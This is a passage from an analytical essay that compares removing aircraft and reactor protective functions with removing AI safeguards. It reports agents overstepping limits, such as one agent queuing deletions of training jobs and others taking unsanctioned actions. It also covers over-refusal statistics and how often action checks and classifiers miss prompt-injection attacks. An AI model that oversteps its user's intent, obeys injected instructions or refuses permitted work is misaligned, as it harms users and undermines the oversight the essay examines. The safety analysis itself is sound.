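An incident in 2006 suggests that specific experience helps. Two of the manufacturer's pilots were stall-testing a closely related aircraft over Nebraska with frost on its wing, and it stalled without the shaker or the pusher. Within four seconds it was upside down. It rolled several times and lost about 11,000 feet in 30 seconds before the pilot regained control, and all six people on board survived with minor injuries. But this was only one flight, and the crew had mistakenly gone ahead with the test after a mechanic told them about the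 frost. The same recovery would also have come too late at the height where most stick pushers matter.

After that incident the manufacturer wrote a training syllabus for stall tests but put it only in an internal procedure, not in the manuals that owners use. The aircraft have since gone out of production, so there are no longer any production test pilots for them. A former Hawker test pilot told the NTSB that no school teaches stall test flying and that he had learned it from colleagues. An organisation can therefore lose a skill even if the people who have it remain competent.

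The NTSB asked Textron Aviation, which now holds the design approval, to set training and experience requirements for pilots who fly these tests and write a proper test plan. It also wanted recovery procedures in the manuals for ordinary crews, because even in normal service, ice or damage that they can't see could make the wing stall before the pusher acts. Such requirements are practical for test flights, which owners can leave to a few specialists, but removing a stick pusher from an airliner would require every crew to have the specialists' skill.

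Practising in a real aircraft is also dangerous. In 2003 an instructor in Beaumont, Texas, asked a trainee in an older aircraft of the same family to demonstrate an approach to a stall in the landing configuration. The aircraft stalled and entered a flat spin, and all three people on board died. Simulators avoid this risk, but if a training programme depends on flight practice, the comparison between removing and keeping a pusher has to include that risk.

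### What would settle more

Training improved pilots' performance in these experiments, sometimes greatly, but the results don't come close to showing that trained pilots are as reliable as an automatic device. All 20 pilots in the 2017 experiment recovered from the surprise stall, but with so small a sample the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The NRC's rough figure for the failure rate of automatic reactor controls was 0.01 per cent. A stick pusher may do worse than that, particularly with ice on the wing. But there is no evidence that any amount of training brings a surprised crew's failure rate near 0.01 per cent, and the evidence on forgetting suggests that pilots have to repeat the training to keep the improvement.

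Airlines could fit simulator trials like those proposed for response times into their pilots' regular training. They could begin some sessions with an unannounced stall on approach, before any briefing or warm-up. The pilots should fly as normal two-person crews. The results would show how much the pilots had retained since their last session, and so give the value of qh that matters in service.

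If the airline assigned crews at random to fly with the pusher working or disconnected, the difference in failure rates between the two groups would directly estimate qh − qa. With the values from the invented example, 10 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the airline would need about 85 crews in each group to detect the difference reliably.

Comparing two kinds of training would take more crews. Researchers would need about 435 crews for each course to tell a 10 per cent failure rate from a 5 per cent one, so several airlines would have to share their results. Half the crews should return after six months and half after twelve, to show how fast the skill fades.

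These trials would probably still underestimate qh, because pilots expect trouble in a simulator. Flight recorder data can provide a partial check. If crews take longer to lower the nose after a real stick shaker than after a simulated one, the difference shows roughly how much the simulator overstates their performance.

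## Removing automated safeguards from AI systems

Testing operators without warning is much cheaper in software than in a flight simulator. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the US AI developer Anthropic, describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received a dangerous command from an AI system, and only about one in seven rejected it. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing a human check with an automatic one. For much of 2026, the US Defense Department argued for nearly the opposite, with fewer restrictions from the developer and more decisions by its own officials.

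### Refusals, classifiers and action checks

This section covers large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text and use them to produce answers. Given software tools, a model can also act as an agent that runs commands, edits files and sends data, sometimes for hours without human involvement.

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests. Users can't switch off this *trained refusal*, because it is part of the model. To loosen it, the developer usually has to train another version. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that declines fewer requests for legitimate security work.

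A *classifier* is a separate program that examines what the user sends or what the model produces, and can block, record or redirect the exchange. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, handed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A developer can turn a classifier off for one customer and leave it on for everyone else.

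An *action check* examines an agent's commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the one in its programming agent, Claude Code. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo them later. Everything else goes to a classifier, which compares the command with what the user has asked for. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If the answer is no, a slower second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

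In a usage policy, the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes. Unlike an automated safeguard, the promise does not itself block those uses. A developer can relax the terms of the contract without changing the software safeguards, such as classifiers, or the reverse.

### What people would do instead

Someone who removes an automated action check can replace it with the closest human equivalent, approval by a person. The user sees each proposed command and accepts or rejects it before it runs. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026.

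A person can also review logs afterwards. This suits actions that are easy to undo, which is why Anthropic lets through edits inside a project. Reviewing logs doesn't help if the agent has already published a secret.

Once something has gone wrong, a response team stops the agent, withdraws its passwords and access rights, and restores what it can. The team's value depends on how soon it finds out and how much of the damage is reversible.

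For a chatbot, the equivalent of approving each action would be having a person read every answer to a sensitive question before the user sees it. A hospital or laboratory might manage this for its own staff, but a service with millions of users could not.

### Legitimate work that safeguards block

The practical argument for removing safeguards is that they interfere with people's jobs. Security researchers take apart malicious software, look for weaknesses in programs and test whether an attacker could exploit them. Attackers ask for help with many of the same tasks, so a classifier that uses only the text of a request will sometimes block a researcher. OpenAI acknowledges that defenders may need to go beyond analysis and confirm in a controlled environment that a weakness is exploitable.

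The best-documented case in medicine and public health involves the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it learned of it. The court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. The case shows that safeguards can wrongly block public health work, but not how often they do. The remedy was narrower than removing the safeguards for everyone.

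Another argument for removal is about who should decide. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who are accountable to the president and the public. On this view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if they are part of its sensitive systems, and that operational control does not belong to a technology company.

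### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, since March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

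The company gave different reasons for the two restrictions. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Its main concern about surveillance was that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Tests could in principle settle whether Claude is reliable enough, but the surveillance concern is a question for legislators as much as engineers.

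In late February and early March 2026, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged these actions in two courts, and the judges disagreed about what the restrictions meant.

The California court ruled for Anthropic in August and described the restrictions on military use as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. On these facts, accepting the department's clause would have changed the contract but not the software. The court also noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

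In September the federal appeals court in Washington, the DC Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the department, and its majority gave more weight to the model itself. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users had asked for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

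The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority in Washington held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery.

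The worry about trained refusals is fair, because a commander who depends on a model needs to know beforehand what it will decline to do and can't switch off a refusal in the middle of an operation. But the government's most prominent example, the CDC's trouble with the commercial version, is weak evidence about Claude Gov. The department could get better evidence by running a large sample of its own tasks through Claude Gov and counting the refusals. If there were very few, the dispute would be almost entirely about the contract.

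The department's later complaint was also about the contract. In a November CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), under secretary Emil Michael objected to terms of service that ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That list is broader than the two restrictions the California court says Anthropic refused to drop.

OpenAI's contracts with the department also have limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The department's quarrel with Anthropic is therefore hard to explain as an objection to all written limits. The exact wording, or who decides whether a use breaks the limit, may have mattered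 more.

The case was still open in late November 2026. The department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies can use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

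### Scale, speed and misuse

People who want to keep automatic safeguards argue that there are too many decisions for people to make. Anthropic estimates that a programmer answering permission requests has to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Some customers leave agents running overnight, when nobody is there to approve anything.

Agents can also do damage quickly. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The action check stopped the commands before they ran. An operator who had to approve each command might also have stopped them, but one who read the logs the next morning would have been too late.

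The argument from misuse is different because the user may be the source of the danger. Asking for the user's approval gives no protection if they want to build a weapon or break into a network. Anthropic relied on this argument in April 2026, when it gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's approach of giving more people access but checking who they were.

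Scale is also a drawback of automated safeguards, because a classifier that wrongly blocks a certain kind of laboratory question blocks it for every laboratory that uses the model. One overcautious reviewer affects only a few colleagues. The developer can correct the classifier for everyone at once, but only after somebody reports the error.

### One model with different safeguards

As a compromise, companies increasingly vary the safeguards by customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is available to the public, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. According to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 is available only through the company's trusted access programmes, with safeguards designed to allow work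 in cybersecurity and the life sciences. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain US organisations at its release.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automatic identity checks for individuals and a small group of partner organisations. In April the company added higher tiers and gave customers in the top ones access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. It continued the programme with its next model, GPT-5.5. Approved defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware, look for weaknesses or test fixes. OpenAI says the safeguards still block password theft and attacks on other people's systems.

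Under this arrangement, the developer judges the person as well as the request. This helps when a defender's request looks the same as an attacker's, but it also gives attackers a reason to steal vetted accounts. From June 2026, OpenAI therefore required individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to use stronger account security. It also forbids customers to resell their access or share it with outsiders.

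Vetting also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A qualified researcher may give an agent a vague instruction, and the agent may delete the wrong files. Developers can address this by loosening the classifiers that restrict what vetted users may ask while keeping the checks on what the agent does.

To judge the compromise, outsiders would need to know how many legitimate requests the safeguards still block at each tier of access, and how many harmful ones they miss. Frequent refusals for vetted researchers would mean the developer has loosened the safeguards too little, while a rise in harmful requests from vetted accounts would mean the identity checks are too weak.

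### How often the classifiers are wrong

The most detailed error rates are for the action check in Claude Code. Anthropic measured wrongful blocking on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. To measure misses, it used 52 real cases where the agent went further than the user wanted and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to the wrong place.

The fast first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic accepted more misses so that the check would interrupt people less. The sample of dangerous actions is small, so the true miss rate with both stages could be between about 8 and 30 per cent.

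Outside testers have reported both better and much worse figures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The miss rate across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Another study used 128 scenarios with deliberately ambiguous instructions for routine maintenance work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the check missed 115 of 142 actions that it should have blocked and blocked 22 of 111 that it should have allowed.

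| Test of the action check | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions, first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, real sessions, both stages | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks, both stages | 5.7% | not measured |
| Apollo Research, artificial attacks, after strengthening | 7% | not given |
| BestHub, ambiguous instructions | 81% | 19.8% |

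These results are compatible because the tests differ so much in difficulty. Even a colleague may not know which actions a vague instruction covers, and in the BestHub study another AI model judged each action before people checked it. An 81 per cent miss rate is therefore a poor estimate for everyday use. It does suggest that the check is much weaker when instructions are unclear, where the user knows something that the classifier doesn't.

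The usefulness of these rates also depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. By Anthropic's figures for both stages, the check would stop about eight of them and wrongly block 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. That may be acceptable in programming, where a wrongly blocked agent usually only has to make one more attempt, but it would be harder to accept in urgent medical work.

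The number of actions an automated check blocks is weak evidence of how much danger it prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at its customer Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that the check is useful. But if each session contained 25 actions, all harmless, and the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them, about 10 per cent of sessions would still include a block.

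All these figures are for action checks. They can't be used to estimate how often a classifier wrongly refuses a biologist or a security researcher, because the classifier screens different material for different dangers.

### Runs with the safeguard on and off

The best way to measure a safeguard's contribution is to run the same tasks with and without it. Trajectory Labs did this for Anthropic in 2026, running 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, an agent reads text containing hidden hostile instructions. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran with full access, 19.03 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With OpenAI's automatic review on, 5.83 per cent did, so the review prevented about two-thirds of them.

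Auto mode made much less difference for Anthropic's newest models. With no permission checks, 0.09 per cent of the attacks succeeded on average, and with auto mode none of 720 did. Nearly all the protection in this test therefore came from the models. The test didn't cover an agent that misunderstands its own user, so these results alone don't show that a company could do without the action check. Anthropic also paid for the evaluation, and OpenAI updated its review system shortly before Anthropic published the results.

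In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with classifiers switched off. There is no readily available record of comparison runs with the classifiers on, so the count does not show how many of these actions they would have prevented.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission requests according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 account. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

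Other figures make habit a more likely explanation. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes for a whole task, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. But they may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all requests off.

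The experiment with 1,053 testers measured attention directly. The testers worked on programming tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, the research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran even if they did. The testers knew the company was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring.

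Testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made them worse, but they were already missing five out of six at the start, so sending fewer requests would not be enough to make this kind of review reliable.

People also added very little to the automatic check. The testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone. If the testers had caught these 116 at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

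Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the study. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own systems, and nobody had told them to watch for dangerous commands. The result is good evidence about ordinary users who approve requests while thinking about something else, but much weaker evidence about the trained, accountable professionals on whom the case for removal relies. A fairer test of that case would use experienced engineers on systems they are responsible for, and ask them only about the few actions that could do serious harm.

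Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. The difference is consistent with the experiment but is not enough to establish that auto mode caused it.

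Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans from 14 August, and in October announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It had earlier acknowledged that switching to auto mode's automatic check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request.

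### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes systems as high-risk if, for example, they screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely, and they must stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

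These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved their start date for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A programming agent is not high-risk just because it can run commands.

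Nothing in Article 14 allows a developer to drop an automatic safeguard because a person is watching. A permission request meets one of the article's requirements by letting the user stop an action, but the oversight may still be ineffective. A developer whose reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers would find it hard to argue that their oversight was effective.

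## Whether the engineering reasoning carries over to AI

The argument for removing a protective function depends on facts about the function, the danger and the operator. It has six premises:

- The function often acts when nothing is wrong, and this is costly.
- Real demands are rare, or another barrier covers them.
- The operator wants the outcome that the function protects.
- The operator has time to act.
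- The operator is trained, and the training works.
- Engineers can test the removal, monitor its effects and reverse it.

The reactor interlock came close to satisfying all six conditions. How close an AI safeguard comes depends on who uses the model and for what. Uses range from a vetted laboratory interpreting only its own diagnostic tests to a service that anyone can use without proving who they are.

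### Blocking harmless requests

False closures of the reactor valves happened about once every eight years per reactor. AI safeguards block harmless requests far more often. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". This is a routine question about stopping a program, but a cautious model may refuse it because it looks like a question about killing.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports how often 100 harmless requests, matched to harmful ones, went unanswered. The model alone refused 8 per cent. With a guard model, a second model that screens the exchange, 26 per cent went unanswered, and with an added instruction that primed the model to refuse, 39 per cent did. When any one layer can block a request, each new layer can add its own mistakes, just as each extra vane can add false alarms to a stick pusher that any single vane can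 trigger.

Refusals probably harm the laboratory more than most users, because its staff routinely use the names of toxins and pathogens and a refusal can delay a diagnosis. The first premise therefore holds for the laboratory.

False blocks are harder to count on a public AI service than in an aircraft. A pilot reports a false push, but someone who gets no answer to a question about self-harm may close the window without reporting it. This supports a common complaint about AI safety work, that over-blocking also harms people and researchers seldom count that harm.

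*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) measured false refusals in an unusual case, where an image was attached to a borderline request. The image made all three models tested more cautious, regardless of what it added. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 51, 34 and 23 percentage points, while harmful answers fell by 18, 5 and 6 points. Many of the harmless requests were questions about privacy, violence or self-harm from people entitled to an answer. An earlier related study reported how well its correction reduced false alarms, but not how many the image had caused.

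These figures give a break-even point. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, the extra caution is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is at least this many times as bad as one wrongful refusal:

(1 − π)/π × (extra harmless refusals ÷ harmful answers prevented)

If one request in a hundred is harmful, the result is 99 × 51 ÷ 18, or about 280, for the first model and 99 × 34 ÷ 5, or about 670, for the second. Real help with a biological weapon is easily more than 670 times as bad as an unanswered question, but an offensive joke is not. The requests were borderline, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer false refusals. Even so, the calculation supports loosening safeguards topic by topic rather than removing them all.

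Averages can also hide who is most affected. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, warns that safety classifiers often over-trigger on content about marginalised groups.

People also disagree about which blocks are wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that, after a check of the test labels, 97 per cent of its guard model's apparent false blocks were genuine errors. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) reports a manual review of 19 refusals of supposedly harmless tasks, in which five were clear mistakes, eleven were appropriate and three were debatable. One of the refused tasks was to post a fake image of a public figure supporting a charity. Flight data can usually show whether a wing was close to stalling, but the danger of a request often depends on what the person meant to do with the answer.

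### Mistakes and misuse

A stick pusher protects against mistakes. The pilots are on board and want to avoid a stall, so they will try to prevent one themselves if engineers remove the pusher. Many AI classifiers protect against misuse. If a developer removes a classifier that blocks questions about weapons, only the person asking is left to prevent the harm. If that person wants a weapon, then qh, the chance that the operator alone fails to prevent the harm, is 1, and training would only make the person more capable of causing it.

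*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which deals with accidental harm, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. Accident investigators usually work on safety. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that people who run a system should generally be assumed to act in good faith and to make the best judgements they can. This is a sensible rule for investigating a crash, but the designer of a public chatbot can't rely on it.

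Engineers do consider some misuse. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about safety terms in Chinese engineering, points out that safety covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and that the standard ISO 21448 includes it. A typical example would be a driver who trusts a driver-assistance feature too much but isn't looking for a way to defeat the brakes.

Misuse also affects the number of demands. Pilots don't let their airspeed decay more often because an airline has removed the pusher, or at least not on purpose. Attackers can look for the least protected model and move to it. If removal multiplies the number of demands by k, the harm that the function prevents is

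d·(k·qh − qa)·Hd

With the invented pusher's values (d = 0.01, qh = 0.1, qa = 0.005) and every bad outcome counted as one loss, the benefit was 0.00095. If k is 10, it rises to 0.00995. A developer that counts attacks while a classifier is on may therefore badly underestimate how many would follow its removal.

The premises about demands and intentions mostly hold for the vetted laboratory. Its staff want to avoid an accident, and the developer has checked who they are. The laboratory's biosafety rules and control over dangerous samples are further barriers, much as the alarms and relief valves were for the reactor. The main exceptions are a malicious employee and a stolen account.

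One weakness may defeat several of these barriers at once. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method for finding dangerous interactions between the parts of a system, and recommends analysing filters, identity checks and monitoring together. For example, a thief with a researcher's password passes the identity check, and also avoids the classifier if the developer has removed it for the researcher's laboratory.

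Agents complicate the distinction because an honest user's agent may read a web page that contains hostile instructions. A check on the agent's actions then protects against both the agent's mistakes and someone else's attack. The user still wants the right outcome, so human review can help if the user notices the problem.

### An agent that takes 10,000 actions

Unlike an aircraft, an agent can usually wait while someone reads a command, because the command does no damage until it runs. But waiting can sometimes cause harm. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies autonomous systems, describes a power cut in San Francisco during which Waymo's self-driving cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and gridlocked the city.

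Waiting also removes much of the reason for using an agent, so companies are tempted to let it work at full speed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can review and the review becomes a reflex.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, and five of them are harmful. An automatic check stops four of the five and wrongly stops 50 harmless actions. These numbers are invented. A shift has 28,800 seconds, which gives the following choices:

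| Design | Time for each human review | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| One person approves everything | 2.88 seconds | 4.3, if the person catches 13.6% |
| The check works alone | no review | 1 |
| One person reviews the 54 stopped actions | almost 9 minutes | 1, plus any that the person wrongly releases |

Someone who wants to remove the check would choose the first design. Anthropic's paid testers rejected a dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time, and a trained engineer might do much better. But to match the check, the engineer would have to catch four of the five dangerous commands while spending under three seconds on each action. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 83 hours, or more than ten people for every shift. If the laboratory's agent took only 50 actions a day, one person would have over nine minutes for each, and removing the check would be a reasonable option.

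People who want to keep and repair the check would choose the second design and try to reduce the check's errors. The 50 false stops may do little harm if the agent can find another way to do the task. A stricter check might catch the fifth harmful action too, but it would probably stop many more harmless ones.

The third design lets a person overrule the check. This rescues harmless actions, but it can't catch the fifth harmful one, because the check has let it through and the person never sees it. It can also make things worse. Let m be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer wrongly releases, H the harm from each one, and c the cost of losing a harmless action. If the reviewer releases all 50 harmless actions, and the reviewer's own time costs nothing, the third design is better than the check alone when

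4·m·H < 50·c

If a harmful action is 100 times as bad as losing a harmless one, the reviewer can release up to one in eight harmful actions. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the limit is one in 80. Nine minutes is enough for a careful person to read a command and find out what it would do, so the first limit seems achievable, but we would need evidence that a reviewer could meet the second.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, the capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review until reaching a minimum of 20 per cent. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who checked the invented agent's actions would reach that minimum after 90 actions, about four minutes into the shift, and would catch roughly one of the five harmful actions. If the same reviewer checked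 only 54 actions, they would still be 92 per cent reliable at the end.

In Turan's own simulation, which used 125 mostly difficult actions, 39 per cent of the dangerous ones got through when a reviewer with this capacity saw every action, but only 22 per cent did when the reviewer saw 72 per cent of the actions. The difference follows from reviewer fatigue, which Turan assumed and did not measure in people. In another test, three AI personas standing in for human reviewers labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic persona called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Harmful actions would therefore be harder to identify in practice than the five in the invented example.

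Random spot checks would rarely find the fifth harmful action. A second person who spent half a shift on them, at 30 seconds each, could examine 480 of the 9,946 actions that the check allowed, and would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. Choosing actions by their consequences makes more sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants only high-impact or uncertain actions to go to people. If 100 of the allowed actions were hard to undo, one person could review those and the 54 stopped actions with just over three minutes for each. The reviewer could catch the fifth harmful action only if it were among the 100, but a miss matters most when the action is hard to undo.

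*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) generalises this into a "delegation envelope". The agent acts freely inside agreed limits, asks a person at the boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone or does nothing. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) combines a similar rule with hard limits, such as a minimum altitude and a battery reserve, that the AI may not override, whatever its reasoning. These hard limits resemble Airbus's envelope protection, but they restrict the AI instead of the pilot.

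### Training the people who supervise

Unlike airline pilots, most people who approve an AI agent's actions have no licence or regular simulator training, and using the agent may weaken the skills they started with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". It cites research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Careless approvals could also become training data for later models, a risk with no close equivalent in a cockpit.

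Mitchell and colleagues propose teaching supervisors to recognise fatigue, rotating them and giving them work that keeps their skills up. Companies could test these measures by sending supervisors harmless imitation attacks at unannounced times, before training and some months after it. Eight hours is a long time to stay alert. In Cummings's driving simulator, people's brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes, even though they were doing the driving themselves.

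Aviation also has more encouraging evidence about operators. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026), something technical goes wrong on about 20 per cent of normal commercial flights, and the pilots usually deal with it. But Pritchett, who heads Penn State's aerospace engineering department, considers people poor at watching for rare failures. Pilots do well with faults they handle as part of their work. A laboratory specialist who runs the tests every day is in a similar position, but someone watching an agent all night is mostly waiting for a rare failure.

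If a company removes a check and the supervisor misses something, the supervisor may get the blame. Kroll and colleagues give the example of an Uber automated car that killed a person in 2018. The system had failed to recognise the victim, but prosecutors charged the safety driver. A person's signature on an approval is therefore weak evidence that the person could have prevented the harm.

### Testing a removal and reversing it

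An AI developer can test the removal of a protective function more easily than reactor owners could. The developer can switch off a classifier for one customer, run the same tasks with and without it, and restore it within minutes if something goes wrong. Reactor owners had to alter wiring and get separate approval for each plant.

Restoring a classifier doesn't undo the harm done while it was off, since a person who received instructions for a weapon still has them. Developers also can't restore safeguards once they have published the model itself, because people keep their copies and can modify them. Even a careful test can go out of date. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change quickly and that experts disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard.

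A change to a central classifier can also reach every customer at once, whereas false vane readings affected one 737 MAX at a time, even though all the aircraft had the same MCAS software. If the classifier screens a million requests an hour, a bad update that makes it wrongly block an additional 1 per cent of them will stop 10,000 harmless requests in the first hour. Complaints would probably expose that fault quickly. If the update instead let more dangerous requests through, the people who benefited would have no reason to report it.

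Protective software has already failed on this scale. Kroll and colleagues describe a faulty update to a security tool that stopped a large share of the world's computers and disrupted transport and financial markets. The tool was meant to protect those computers, so stopping them was a false action in the same sense as a mistaken push.

A gradual change is safer only if someone checks it. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The eighth still contained an old, unused function, which a reused setting switched on. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and nobody had acted on 97 automatic alerts before the market opened. Deleting the unused function would have prevented the loss, which gives some support to removal, but the function protected nobody,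 so deleting it would not have reduced safety. A developer that removes a working classifier should start with a few vetted customers, confirm which systems have changed and make someone responsible for reading the alerts.

### What other authors take from aviation

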